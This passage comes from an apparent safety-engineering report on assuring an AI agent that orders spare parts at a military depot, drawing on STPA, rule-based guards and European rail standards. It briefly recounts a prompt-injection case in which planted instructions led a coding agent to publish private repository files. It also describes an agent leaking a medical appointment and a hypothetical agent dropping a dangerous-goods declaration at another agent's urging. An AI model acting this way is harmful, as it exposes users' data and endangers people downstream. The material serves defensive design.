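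Doshi and colleagues cite a recent case on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Someone planted instructions that made an agent read sensitive files in a private repository and publish their contents publicly. Reading files and publishing changes are both ordinary jobs for a coding agent, but combining them caused the harm. A register that lists permissions one at a time can miss this, so the integrator should also ask what the agent could do with each pair. For example, the depot's agent can read which vehicles are waiting for parts and write to a civilian carrier, so it could reveal how many of the unit's ambulances are off the road.

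Such a leak can happen without an attacker. Doshi and colleagues give the example of a calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting with the user's agreement, but its email to notify colleagues mentions the appointment. The agent's tools for listing events, changing events and sending email all work correctly.

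A common safeguard is to have a person approve the agent's actions, but too many requests wear people down. Doshi and colleagues note that users get used to security warnings and tire of them. If the depot's clerk checked all 200 orders a day and the agent got one in every 1,000 wrong, the clerk would see about one mistake every five days, and few people would stay alert for mistakes that rare.

Giving the clerk more time would not solve the whole problem. Carlucci and colleagues infer from their model of how the work is organised that even a careful reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its work tends to confirm what the agent says it did. They had no data from a real company to test this. The depot could still easily act on it by showing the clerk the mechanic's request and the chosen part before the agent's reasons.

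### Following one order through STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm, rather than from the parts as a register does, and works back to what could cause it. It grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents, which treats safety as a problem of control. A person or a program gives commands and receives feedback, and may give a dangerous command even when nothing has broken. The depot's most important command is to order a part, which means the agent reserves it and books a carrier to deliver it.

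**Losses.** The analyst first lists the outcomes that the people concerned would find unacceptable. Doshi and colleagues identify these by asking what each person values and what harm would follow without it. Mechanics value prompt delivery, so a vehicle left idle for lack of a part is a loss. Drivers never deal with the agent, but they value working brakes, so injury is another loss. The unit's commander might add leaked information about the unit.

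The analyst then looks for hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For example, "a consignment leaves the depot with the wrong safety-critical part" is a hazard. "The model invents a part number" is one possible cause of it, and an analyst who started there might overlook the others. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint, which is that no consignment may leave with the wrong safety-critical part. A second constraint is that if one does leave, somebody must find out before a mechanic fits the part.

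**Control structure.** The next step is a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. The supervisor can stop the agent. The agent sends orders to the two tools, which direct the storeroom and the carrier, and the clerk can block an order. Reservation numbers, stock data and the carrier's confirmation come back up, and any complaints from mechanics follow days later. Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller without the feedback it needs. The depot has that flaw, because the agent and the clerk both see confirmation of the part number but neither learns which part is in the box.

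**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst now asks how placing an order could lead to a hazard. STPA offers four possibilities:

| Type of unsafe action | Example at the depot | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not act | The agent places no order when a valid request is waiting and the part is in stock | It must order the part or pass the request to a clerk |
| The controller acts | The agent orders a brake part of the earlier type when the truck has the later type | It must order only parts that fit the truck as it is now |
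| The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent books the carrier before the clerk has approved a crate of batteries | It must wait for approval before booking |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent keeps a part reserved after the mechanic has cancelled | It must release the part on cancellation |

The last type applies to a reservation, which has a duration, but not to booking a carrier, which happens at a single moment. Each entry states the circumstances that make the action unsafe, because an action such as ordering a brake part is usually right. These must be actual circumstances, such as "when the truck has the later type". "When the agent believes the truck has the earlier type" is a possible cause, so it belongs in the next step. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but an analyst can still overlook examples within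 a type.

**Causal scenarios.** The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose the unit's workshop fits a truck with the later type of brake and nobody updates the maintenance record. A mechanic copies the old type from the record into a request. The agent reads the request correctly and picks the matching part, and the clerk checks the order against the request and approves it. The stock data is current and the carrier arrives on time, but the part will not fit the truck.

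The analyst must also ask how a correct command could have the wrong effect. For example, the agent might reserve the right part, but the inventory tool might substitute another because the shelf is empty. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar incident involving Navy aircraft. During a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the way, so the software chose a better-placed missile, which was live. Apparently nobody had known the software could do this.

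To cover security, the analyst asks how an adversary might forge, alter or block each message. Beginners can get stuck on the last step, building scenarios, so *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for them, which also helps a reviewer look for gaps.

### What a list of components misses

In the brake scenario, the model, the tools and the carrier all work as specified, and the clerk follows the procedure, so a table of component failures would have no row for it. The depot's register has no row for it either, because the agent never reads the maintenance record. The integrator should now add one, naming the unit's workshop as the party in control. The simplest remedy may be to have mechanics read the brake type off the truck.

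STPA also reveals timing problems. Carlucci and colleagues considered an overseer who rightly decides to shut down a coding agent but does so too late, because a warning sat in a queue or the shutdown needed somebody's approval. A depot supervisor could have the same problem. If the agent can handle a day's 200 requests in minutes, a stop command that takes half an hour to authorise would arrive after it had booked every carrier. The supervisor therefore needs a way to hold consignments at the gate as well as a way to stop the agent. A component-by-component list might miss the delay and record only that the stop button works.

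Mirto and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about testing. They observe that evidence about components supports claims about a conventional system when engineers also test a limited set of interactions. An agent's failures often arise from how its planning, memory, tools and users interact over many steps, so separate test reports on the depot's four services would not together support the main claim.

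It is unclear how much better STPA is than older methods. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the traditional methods found and many more, at lower cost. But they are the method's leading advocates, and their handbook mostly omits references. Carlucci and colleagues found STPA useful for AI with little adaptation, but they acknowledge that different analysts working from the same documents would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. They see the benefit as making these judgements open to inspection. The depot therefore has reason to ask a second analyst, perhaps a storeroom supervisor, to draw the control structure independently, and then to compare the results.

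The method also doesn't estimate how often anything happens. Carlucci and colleagues declined even to rank their hazards, because they had no operating data. The depot can use STPA to find that an outdated maintenance record could lead to a wrong dispatch, but only workshop records could show how often this happens.

Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate candidate scenarios and warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. An integrator who uses a model this way also adds another dependency. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists, among the hazards of such a tool, a tampered system description that steers the whole analysis.

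### When the other side also uses an agent

The depot's booking tool is a conventional program, but the carrier could replace it with an agent of its own. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by how much governance the interacting agents share. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may deploy agents under shared rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A deploying organisation has less control in each successive situation, and some failures arise from interactions that no single organisation can control.

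Suppose the depot wants its agent to deliver quickly and the carrier wants its agent to fill trucks. The carrier's agent offers a place on tonight's truck if the crate can travel as general freight. The depot's agent accepts and leaves out the declaration for lithium batteries. Both agents have served their owners' aims, but the dispatch is wrong. The depot could block the booking with a guard, a conventional check that enforces the dangerous-goods rules and is separate from the model. But it couldn't stop the carrier's agent from making the same offer to other customers, whose undeclared batteries might end up beside the depot's brake parts. Only the carrier, or a rule that binds all the parties, could prevent that.

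Reid and colleagues therefore identify who is in a position to act on each risk, which may not be the organisation that suffers the harm. The register's last column should do the same, because an entry such as "the carrier corrects its agent" can't be relied on unless a contract requires it. Their framework covers a selection of failures and does not give an overall rate for them, and they acknowledge gaps in the evidence. It is therefore more useful for finding failures missing from the register than for judging how likely each one is.

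They also warn that organisations can no longer assume that a human is on the other side of an interaction. The depot's mechanics might start using AI assistants to submit their requests. An assistant might always copy the brake type from the maintenance record, whereas a mechanic would sometimes check the truck. It might also mark a request as complete when the carrier reports delivery, before anyone has opened the box. The depot would then miss some of the complaints that reveal wrong dispatches, so its operating limits should specify whether software may submit requests on a mechanic's behalf.

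## Designing the system so that less rests on the model

The integrator can't look inside the hosted model, but it can design the rest of the system so that the model's mistakes rarely lead to wrong dispatches.

### Where the trust should come from

In what Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability perspective, engineers accept that an AI component will sometimes fail, and surround it with simpler parts whose behaviour they can explain and check. The safety argument then depends mainly on those parts. Engineers already used similar methods for bought software of uncertain quality, for example in cars. The Military Aviation Authority likewise advises developers to make the AI's role less critical.

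Bloomfield and Rushby call the opposing view, that trust has to come from the model itself, the trustworthiness perspective.

The main reason for taking the dependability perspective is that nobody can explain a large model's behaviour in enough detail for strong assurance. Safeguards built into the model have the further weakness of sharing its interpretation of the situation. If the model misreads a request for a left-hand part as one for a right-hand part, a safeguard inside it starts from the same mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby compare relying on adjustments to the model to letting a fox guard a henhouse.

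The main reason for the opposing view is that simple parts cannot exercise judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby recount a test in which ChatGPT played an assistance robot watching a woman with several bags leave a supermarket and reach for a small child's hand. ChatGPT explained why the robot should offer to carry some bags and not take the child's hand. Nobody could write enough rules to cover every choice of this kind.

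Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that language models lack a model of the world and will therefore keep failing unpredictably. That claim may not hold as models improve, but the case for external checks doesn't depend on it. Even if the depot's model almost always chose the right part, the integrator couldn't explain why it did. Bloomfield and Rushby fear that better models will tempt builders to remove external checks just as more people come to rely on the systems.

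### Six design choices

With **narrow permissions**, the integrator can claim that the agent cannot buy parts or alter stock records, whatever the model produces. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest choosing a job that makes such limits easier to set. For example, a driverless shuttle on its own track doesn't need the sophisticated vision that it would need in traffic. The depot could similarly start with one type of truck, though clerks would then have to handle everything else. Permissions also can't stop the agent from misusing a permitted action, such as by ordering the wrong brake part.

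**Reversible actions** give people time to correct a mistake. Staff can cancel a reservation or a carrier booking until the truck leaves. If the depot released consignments in two batches a day, the integrator could claim that no order becomes final before a check has run. Batches would also limit how many copies of a repeated mistake leave together. However, orders could wait up to half a day, and nobody else could use the reserved parts in the meantime. The delay doesn't help if nobody notices the mistake, and some actions can't be reversed at all, such as telling a carrier which vehicles are out of action.

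**A rule-based guard** blocks any order that breaks a written rule. The depot's guard could require every lithium battery to have a declaration and every part number to be listed in the catalogue for the vehicle's type. The integrator then has to show that a short conventional program enforces these rules, not that the model always follows them. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled aircraft that must stay within a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system detects when the aircraft strays, and a conventional guidance system takes over.

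Guards can also cause problems. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses automatic emergency braking, which engineers can assure strongly for a narrow job such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. The system does nothing about other hazards, and it may brake unnecessarily or too hard, in which case the car behind may hit the braking car. If the depot's guard wrongly blocked one order in 50, clerks would have four extra orders to examine each day. The guard can also develop faults, such as an outdated parts list that might make it reject every order for a new vehicle.

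**Independent data** matters because a guard can apply its rules perfectly to a false record. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control system, whose developers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. If the depot's guard used a separate hand count of the shelves, the integrator could claim that one wrong stock record would not mislead both the agent and the guard. Staff would have to make the count and resolve any disagreement with the feed. The count wouldn't help if the same mistake, such as a wrong label on a box, affected both sources.

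**Human approval** supports the claim that a person with authority accepted the order. The clerk may also know things that no database contains, and can telephone the mechanic. Approval takes the clerk's time and delays the order. People can also miss an error even when the evidence is in front of them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the 1989 crash of a British Midland airliner at Kegworth in England. A fan blade broke in the left engine and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots knew earlier versions of the aircraft, in which smoke would have meant a fault in the right engine, so they shut that one down. Several instruments correctly indicated the left engine, but the pilots continued to believe the fault was in the right one, and 47 people died.

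**Fallback to a manual process** supports the claim that the unit will still get its parts when the agent stops. It requires keeping enough trained clerks, and it can't catch an error that nobody has noticed. The clerks' error rate is also twice the agent's threshold, and it may rise if they receive mainly the difficult requests.

In a nuclear power station, a control system runs the plant, and a limitation system can intervene to keep it within a safe range while it continues to operate. If that fails, a separate shutdown system stops the plant. The safety argument depends on the shutdown system, while the limitation system reduces the number of costly shutdowns. The depot could add a similar intermediate step by asking the mechanic to confirm any part that is unusual for the vehicle before the guard has to block anything.

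### Mistakes that break no rule

Suppose a mechanic asks for a front brake kit for "the recovery truck with the new winch". The winch adds weight, so the truck needs a stronger kit. The catalogue lists both the standard and the stronger kit for that type of truck, and the agent picks the standard one. The agent has permission to order it, the stock data is correct and the guard finds the part number on the list. The clerk approves the order unless they know about the winch. The wrong safety-critical part then leaves the depot even though no person or system has broken a written rule.

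The integrator could add a rule about winches, but there may be too many such cases to cover one by one. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with an example from Philip Koopman, a researcher on the safety of self-driving cars. In it, two systems each have one serious failure per million uses. One has 100 possible faults that each appear once in 100 million uses, while the other has 100,000 that each appear once in 100 billion. After a billion uses, engineers would have seen all the first system's faults but only about 1% of the second's. Fixing each fault as it appeared would make the first system much safer but hardly change the second.

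A broad rule such as "never send an unsuitable part" would not help, because the guard would have to understand the situation to apply it. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that a guard on a writing assistant may not be able to tell whether a user wants help with a second language or is plagiarising. The depot's case should therefore claim only that the guard blocks violations of named rules. The rest of the case needs evidence about how often the agent misjudges a request, so part of the argument will always depend on the model.

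### Promises that depend on other promises

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to combine claims about separate parts. Each part comes with a contract, which states a property that the part will provide if certain assumptions hold. The guarantee of one part can then serve as an assumption of the next. The depot's contracts might look like this:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Stock feed | Storeroom staff record every movement | The record matches the shelf |
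| Agent | The request describes the vehicle correctly; the record matches the shelf | The order is for a part that fits, with a stated error rate |
| Guard | The vehicle list is correct; the record matches the shelf | It blocks a stated share of wrong orders |
| Storeroom | The order names the right part and shelf | The box contains the part in the order |

If a guarantee fails, it no longer supports the parts that assume it. The table also shows that the agent and the guard both rely on the stock record.

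*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three such layers for AI agents. Its example is a care-home robot that must visit three rooms and check on the residents without disturbing anyone's rest. The user layer checks the plan against the instructions and policies before the robot looks at its surroundings, and would reject a visit during rest hours. The operational layer checks the actual conditions and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer controls movement and stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

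Each layer works only with some probability, and the chain rule combines them:

P(safe) = P(user layer holds) × P(operational layer holds, given the user layer) × P(functional layer holds, given both)

With illustrative values, this gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857, so about one run in seven would violate some requirement. The rule doesn't assume that the layers fail independently, because each later probability covers only the runs in which the earlier layers held. If the user layer removes plans that would have caused problems later, the other layers may do better on the remaining plans.

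The probabilities must all describe the same runs, but in this example they don't. Bensalem and colleagues also calculate P(safe) from how often the layers fail together. The two results should agree, but the second is 0.826 because the assumed rates of joint failure conflict with the assumed conditional probabilities. They also offer a simpler formula as a lower bound, but it gives 0.830, which is higher than the exact value of 0.826 from the same inputs, so an assurance case shouldn't use it.

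Bensalem and colleagues call protection within a single layer "categorically insufficient" because the necessary information arrives at different times. Nobody can know before the robot sets out whether each room will be free, or before it moves whether someone will step in front of it. The claim is much narrower than it first appears. They concede in an appendix that certifying safety with one layer is not logically impossible. Their conclusion follows from three requirements they set, including that a check on authorisation must finish before any action begins. They also count a single component that makes the three checks at different times as three layers with hidden boundaries.

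Bensalem and colleagues justify checking authorisation first by arguing that physical actions are generally irreversible, but at the depot, staff can cancel the agent's reservations and bookings until the truck leaves. One thorough inspection at the gate, with access to the request, the truck's details and the open crate, could in principle catch every wrong dispatch. It would be slow, and would find mistakes only after they had wasted half a day, so earlier checks would still be worthwhile. Each check should happen where the information it needs is available. A guard that runs at booking, for example, cannot check what a storeroom worker will later put in the box.

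### Requiring a proof before each action

A rule-based guard relies on its author to foresee which actions could cause harm. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) places more of that work on the agent. The people concerned specify conditions that must stay true, and engineers describe everything each tool might do. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a formal proof that the call will keep those conditions true. A program called the Airlock checks the proof, which is usually easy even when finding it is hard, and makes the call only if the proof is correct.

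In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The contract limits spending to €2,000 including fees, requires every hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to go only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the hotel has no rating, so the agent cannot prove that the booking meets the contract, and the Airlock blocks it. The agent then obtains a rating for the hotel, but the rating is 5, so it still cannot make the booking. The Airlock needs no information about the agent's motives. The agent can still divide the budget as it likes, provided it proves that each payment keeps the total within the limit.

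Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold throughout the contract for every possible agent, including a hostile one. The result depends on assumptions about the rest of the system:

- The proof checker and the Airlock work correctly.
- The descriptions of the tools cover everything the tools can do.
- The agent has no other way to act.
- The records match the world.
- The written conditions are enough to ensure the intended safety.

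The last two assumptions would be hard to support at the depot. If the stock feed lists a shelf as holding the later type of brake part when it holds the earlier type, the agent could correctly prove that its order matches the record, and the depot would still ship the wrong part. People can also agree to the wrong conditions, as in Ciliberto and colleagues' example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match.

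Proofs don't remove the need for judgement either. Where no formula can settle a question, such as whether a hotel suits a family, the contract names an "expert" whose verdict counts as true. This could be a particular AI model with a fixed prompt. The depot could use such a model to decide which kit suits the truck with the winch, but the argument would then depend on a model again.

The method also doesn't guarantee that the agent completes its task, because it may not find a proof in time. Ciliberto and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how often this happens and how much overhead the method adds. For now, the depot would gain little from proofs for simple rules, since an ordinary guard can check whether a battery has a declaration. Proofs could be more useful for conditions that span many orders, such as a limit on how many brake kits the agent may hold in reserve at once.

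### When one fault defeats both protections

The chain rule also applies to the agent and its guard, but here a wrong dispatch requires both to fail:

P(wrong dispatch) = P(agent errs) × P(guard misses the error, given that the agent erred)

An agent error here means an order that would become a wrong dispatch if nothing stopped it. If the agent makes one error per 1,000 requests, a figure that testing would have to support, and the guard misses 5% of them, then the agent makes 10 errors per 10,000 requests and the guard misses 0.5, which is half the threshold of 1. The calculation leaves out the clerk's approval because nobody has yet measured how many errors the clerk catches.

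The 5% figure might come from a trial in which engineers gave the guard wrong orders and accurate stock data. In service, some errors begin in the stock feed, which the guard also reads. Such a fault is a shared cause, meaning one fault that defeats two protections which the argument treats as separate. If 10% of the agent's errors come from the feed and the guard misses all of those, the result changes:

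| Share of errors from the feed | Feed errors, all missed | Other errors missed | Wrong dispatches per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% of 10 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 5% of 9 = 0.45 | 1.45 |
| 2%, with an independent stock count | 0.2 | 5% of 9.8 = 0.49 | 0.69 |

With a 10% share, the depot would miss its target, making a wrong dispatch about every 34 days instead of every 100 days as the simple calculation suggested. Better rules would hardly help, because even if the guard caught every other error, the feed would still cause 1 wrong dispatch per 10,000 requests, leaving no margin. An independent stock count that cuts the shared part to 2% would lower the rate to 0.69, and the depot would meet its target.

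The depot misses its target if more than about 5.3% of the agent's errors come from a cause that the agent and the guard share. At one error per 1,000 requests, the depot would need 500 days of work to collect 100 errors. If engineers traced those errors and found that 2 came from a shared cause, the usual 95% range for the true share would be about 0.2% to 7%, which extends above the 5.3% limit. The integrator therefore also has to argue from the design, by tracing where the agent and the guard get each piece of information and showing that the sources are separate.

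Bloomfield and Rushby warn against assuming that different protections fail independently. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 uses would fail together once in 100 million only if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no feasible way to validate such independence, because some situations are hard for every system. At the depot, for example, the unusual brakes on the truck with the winch could mislead the agent, the guard and the clerk, although each uses a different method.

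The guard and the independent count still greatly reduce how much the system depends on the model. If the 5% and 2% figures hold, the agent could err about once in 690 requests and still meet the threshold, compared with only once in 10,000 without the guard and the count. The calculation leaves a margin of 0.31 wrong dispatches per 10,000 requests, which has to cover everything the calculation omits, including outdated maintenance records and storeroom workers who pick up the wrong box.

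## Building on parts certified by others, as rail does

The guard and the independent stock count reduce how much the depot relies on its model, but the agent still needs four services run by other organisations. Railways have a similar problem, because one station's signalling may contain equipment from several suppliers. Repeating every supplier's safety work at every station would be slow and expensive, so European rail standards let a company build on its suppliers' safety cases, as long as somebody meets the conditions attached to them.

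### How European rail approves a system

Three standards from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, cover most of the subject. EN 50126 sets out the overall process for managing reliability, availability, maintainability and safety. EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and their safety cases. EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), covers software. The latest edition of EN 50129, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), keeps the same main headings for safety cases. The previous edition, which the Dutch standards body published as NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), can stay in force until May 2029.

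Under the 2018 edition, a safety case has six parts:

1. The definition of the system gives the exact version of everything in it.
2. The quality management report shows that the company controlled the quality of its work.
3. The safety management report shows that the company followed the required safety process.
4. The technical safety report explains why the design is safe, including when something breaks, and lists the conditions for using it.
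5. The part on related safety cases names the other cases that this one relies on, and accounts for their conditions.
6. The conclusion argues that the system is safe enough if its users meet its own conditions.

Safety cases also come in three kinds, and a more specific one can build on a more general one. The rail examples below involve an interlocking, the equipment that stops signals from sending two trains onto conflicting routes.

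| Kind of safety case | What it covers | Rail example | Equivalent at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic product | A part, whatever its use | A device that operates signals | The hosted model |
| Generic application | A type of use | An interlocking for a class of similar stations | A spare-parts agent for any depot |
| Specific application | One installation | The interlocking at one station | The agent at this depot, with its own shelves and mechanics |

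Only a case for a specific application can support acceptance into service, according to a template from CRR, the Irish rail regulator. So even a well-argued case for the hosted model would not be enough to put the depot's agent into service.

EN 50129 grades each safety function by how often it may fail dangerously. Safety integrity level (SIL) 1 requires less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 requires less than one per 100 million hours. Functions with looser targets than SIL 1 fall under "Basic Integrity". The depot's threshold of one wrong dispatch every 1,200 hours is about 80 times too loose for SIL 1, so on this scale the agent would need only Basic Integrity.

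A low failure rate is not enough to qualify for a SIL. The rates in the scale apply to random faults, such as a worn-out component. EN 50129 holds that nobody can quantify systematic failures, so each level also requires particular development methods. A language model's errors are mostly systematic, so even excellent test results at the depot would not qualify it for a SIL.

A safety assessor who is independent of the people who design, operate and maintain the system also has to judge whether it is fit for its purpose. The assessor may choose how to examine the system, for example by interviewing staff or watching tests. At Basic Integrity, though, the assessor checks only the early work, up to the choice of integrity level. If the depot copied this rule, an agent that could send out the wrong brakes would get little independent examination. The risk owner should therefore ask for an independent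 assessment of the whole case.

### One condition from supplier to operator

A supplier cannot foresee every use of a part, so its safety case lists what users must do or ensure for the part to be safe. EN 50129 calls these requirements safety-related application conditions. Each condition needs an identifier, a recipient and at least one hazard that could arise, or become much more likely, if nobody met it. The recipient must be able to understand the condition without consulting other documents. The next company in the supply chain must either show with evidence that it has met the condition or pass all or part of it to whoever comes next.

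Suppose a supplier makes a signal controller with two identical channels. The signal can wrongly turn green only if both channels have failed. Each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failure stays hidden until somebody tests the controller. EN 50129 gives an approximate formula for such a pair:

rate of dangerous failure ≈ 2 × (failure rate of one channel)² × (time to detect and deal with a failure)

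With a test every 24 hours, the result is 2 × (1/10,000)² × 24, or about one dangerous failure in 2 million hours. With a test every 30 days, it is about one in 70,000 hours, which is too frequent even for SIL 1. The supplier therefore attaches a condition to the controller, "Test at least every 24 hours", and links it to the hazard of a wrong green signal. The formula also requires that the channels have no shared cause of failure.

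A second company designs an interlocking for small stations and programs it to test each controller whenever its signal changes. A test report shows that this works. Testing this way meets the condition only for signals that change every day, so the company passes on a narrower condition: "Test any signal that has not changed for 24 hours."

An engineer then installs the interlocking at one station. The timetable shows that 18 of the 20 signals change every day, while the other two, signals 7 and 12, protect a siding that trains seldom use. The engineer records the timetable as evidence for the 18 and tells the operator to test the other two every day. The operator adds this test to the station's daily checklist and keeps the signed checklists.

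The siding's safety now depends on a staff member remembering to run the tests. If the tests happen only once a month, the dangerous failure rate of those two signals rises thirtyfold, although the equipment has not changed. An assessor who read only the supplier's case would miss the problem.

EN 50129 also warns about conditions that are ambiguous, that nobody could reasonably apply, or that people wrongly believe they have met. It notes that more generic systems usually need more conditions, because their makers know less about how people will use them. A language model that can attempt almost any written task is an extreme case of a generic system.

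Many conditions are left for people to meet. In *Digital Train Control*, Erskine and Milburn (2019) explain that when the technology cannot meet a condition, it usually becomes a task in the railway's rule book. The British manual for train drivers was 948 pages long. An autonomous train, they note, has no driver to take on such tasks. The depot still has clerks, but with every condition it passes to them, they must do some of the work that the agent was supposed to take over.

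### Reusing approvals and past experience

If one railway has accepted a generic product or application, another should base its own acceptance on the existing independent assessment, a practice the industry calls cross-acceptance. EN 50129 rules this out for specific applications, because the conditions at one station may not hold at another. By the same reasoning, a second depot couldn't adopt the first depot's approval, since its trucks, catalogue and clerks would differ. The second depot could reuse an assessment of the agent's general design if it met the conditions again.

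Some parts have no safety case to reuse. EN 50716 allows pre-existing software if it meets certain requirements, as SIST (2024), the Slovenian standards body, summarises. EN 50129 has its own rules for complex equipment that nobody developed to rail standards, such as a commercial computer. The company must know at least what the equipment does, how it connects to other parts, how often it fails and under what conditions it works. For each dangerous way it could fail, the company has three options:

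- show that the failure cannot credibly happen
- provide a full safety demonstration for the equipment
- detect the failure from outside and bring the system to a safe state in time

The depot cannot claim that its model will never pick the wrong brake part, and it cannot provide a full safety demonstration for a model it didn't build. It therefore has to rely on external protection, which the guard provides. EN 50129 also requires a company that can't tell which of the equipment's failures are dangerous to count them all as dangerous. For the depot, this could mean treating every model error as a possible wrong dispatch, including errors that would only duplicate an order.

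The company also needs a plan for changes to the equipment, and EN 50129 gives the example of turning off automatic software updates. With a hosted model, the depot can at best request a fixed version for as long as the provider offers one.

Past service may also serve as evidence. EN 50129 accepts it for the tools engineers use to design and check a system. A company may call a tool "proven in use" if it has confirmed that the tool suits its purpose and has a record of successful projects, known problems and successive versions. Erskine and Milburn expected the safety case for AI train control to develop in a similar way, through experience accumulated with a driver on board.

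Frequent changes to a model undermine such claims, because a record of success applies only to the version that produced it. When engineers change conventional software, they can often show which functions are affected and repeat only the relevant tests. Retraining a model can alter its behaviour anywhere, so it is hard to tell which parts of the old record still apply. If the depot's provider replaced the model every 90 days, each version would handle at most 18,000 requests. In that time, an agent exactly at the threshold would make about 1.8 wrong dispatches and the human desk about 3.6, too small a difference to distinguish them reliably.

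A provider that cites the millions of people already using its model would have a stronger case if it could show how often the same version had chosen vehicle parts correctly. Most users do other things with the model, and many errors go unreported.

### Rail's attempt to admit machine learning

Existing rail standards offer little help with machine learning. EN 50716 discusses the challenges of machine learning only in general terms. According to CENELEC (2026), the standard's table of software techniques makes no recommendation for or against AI, even at Basic Integrity. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment out for comment since April 2026, adds guidance on AI but no new requirements.

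*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reviews why the usual software evidence doesn't work for a trained model that detects obstacles. As with a language model, engineers cannot trace its behaviour to individual requirements, and reviewers cannot check its millions of parameters by reading them. Measuring how much of the code the tests run is also nearly useless, because processing a single random image can run most of it.

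As a remedy, they propose dividing the operating limits into many small, precisely described situations, then checking that the training data covers each one and that the model performs well in it. They expect this to support Basic Integrity and perhaps a low SIL. For anything stricter, the wider system would have to compensate for the model's errors. The depot could test its agent in a similar way, for example on left-hand brake parts for one type of truck, but someone would still have to think to include cases like the truck with the new winch.

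The most detailed attempt was safe.trAIn, a German project to develop a safety case for a driverless regional train that would use AI to detect people and heavy obstacles on the track. In the keynote *safe.trAIn*, Zeller (2025) said the project's target was to miss no more than 1% of these people and obstacles, on the principle that the system should be as good overall as a driver.

It is hard to say how good a driver is. Thomas and Conrad report that a common assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours would set a demanding target for the machine. But they also cite a finding that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. That figure isn't directly comparable with the project's 1%, since a driver may see an obstacle and still be unable to stop in time.

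The argument relied on a suitable development process, redundant detectors, some understanding of why the system reaches its results, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in service. The design used AI detectors alongside conventional ones, with cameras, laser sensors and a map.

The project organised the evidence about AI using the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, a method that Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues describe in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024). The team lists the known weaknesses of AI that apply to its system, breaks each into specific goals, turns those goals into requirements that are either met or not, and gathers evidence for each requirement.

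They apply it to a model that marks which parts of a camera image show the track. One concern is inaccurate labels in the training images. For example, one worker might mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track structure. The goals are a sound labelling process, checks on the labels and their effect, and automatic detection of bad ones. One of the resulting requirements compares a model trained on accurate labels with the same type of model trained on deliberately inaccurate ones:

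|performance with accurate labels − performance with inaccurate labels| ≤ ε

If the difference is small, the labelling errors that the team tested do little harm. The method replaces a vague worry about such errors with a test that a model can fail. But the team has to choose the limit ε by expert judgement, and meeting the limit for one component may show little about the safety of the whole train. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't estimate the probability of harm. On a slide about such machine-learning measurements, Zeller asked, "Is this really 'evidence'? For what?"

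Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, list 22 concerns for the train and give methods for dealing with 17 of them. They set one aside as irrelevant, which is that the meaning of what the model must recognise could change over time. They reason that people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. The project could not show that it had dealt with the other four:

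- Simulated images may differ from real ones in ways that matter.
- The model may fail in rare situations, and nobody has a reliable way to find them all.
- The project did not address how to measure and limit the model's uncertainty.
- Conditions on the line may drift away from the training data. Methods for detecting this exist, but the project had not applied them to the train.

Assessors examined an example safety case that covered only certain functions and AI-specific questions. *Safe.trAIn* (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025), the final report from the German standards body DIN, describes assessments of concepts and two project-specific standards. None of this amounted to approval for a train to carry passengers without a driver.

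Some in the industry doubt that such a case can succeed. In *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, a presentation for the International Union of Railways, Henon (2025) calls the usual safety demonstration "difficult (impossible ?)" for machine learning. He argues that rail safety depends on knowing how engineers built a system, and that nobody knows what decision rules a model has learned.

Henon instead has the model propose an answer that conventional software can check. In his demonstration, a model proposes the path of the track from a camera image. A safety controller without machine learning then looks for the rails in a second camera's image and checks that they are parallel and 1,435 mm apart. It reports the line as clear only as far as it can confirm the rails. The model was trained on just 650 images from a train video game and was about 90% accurate, but the safety argument doesn't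 rely on its accuracy. If the model proposes a bad path, the controller should reject it and the train should stop.

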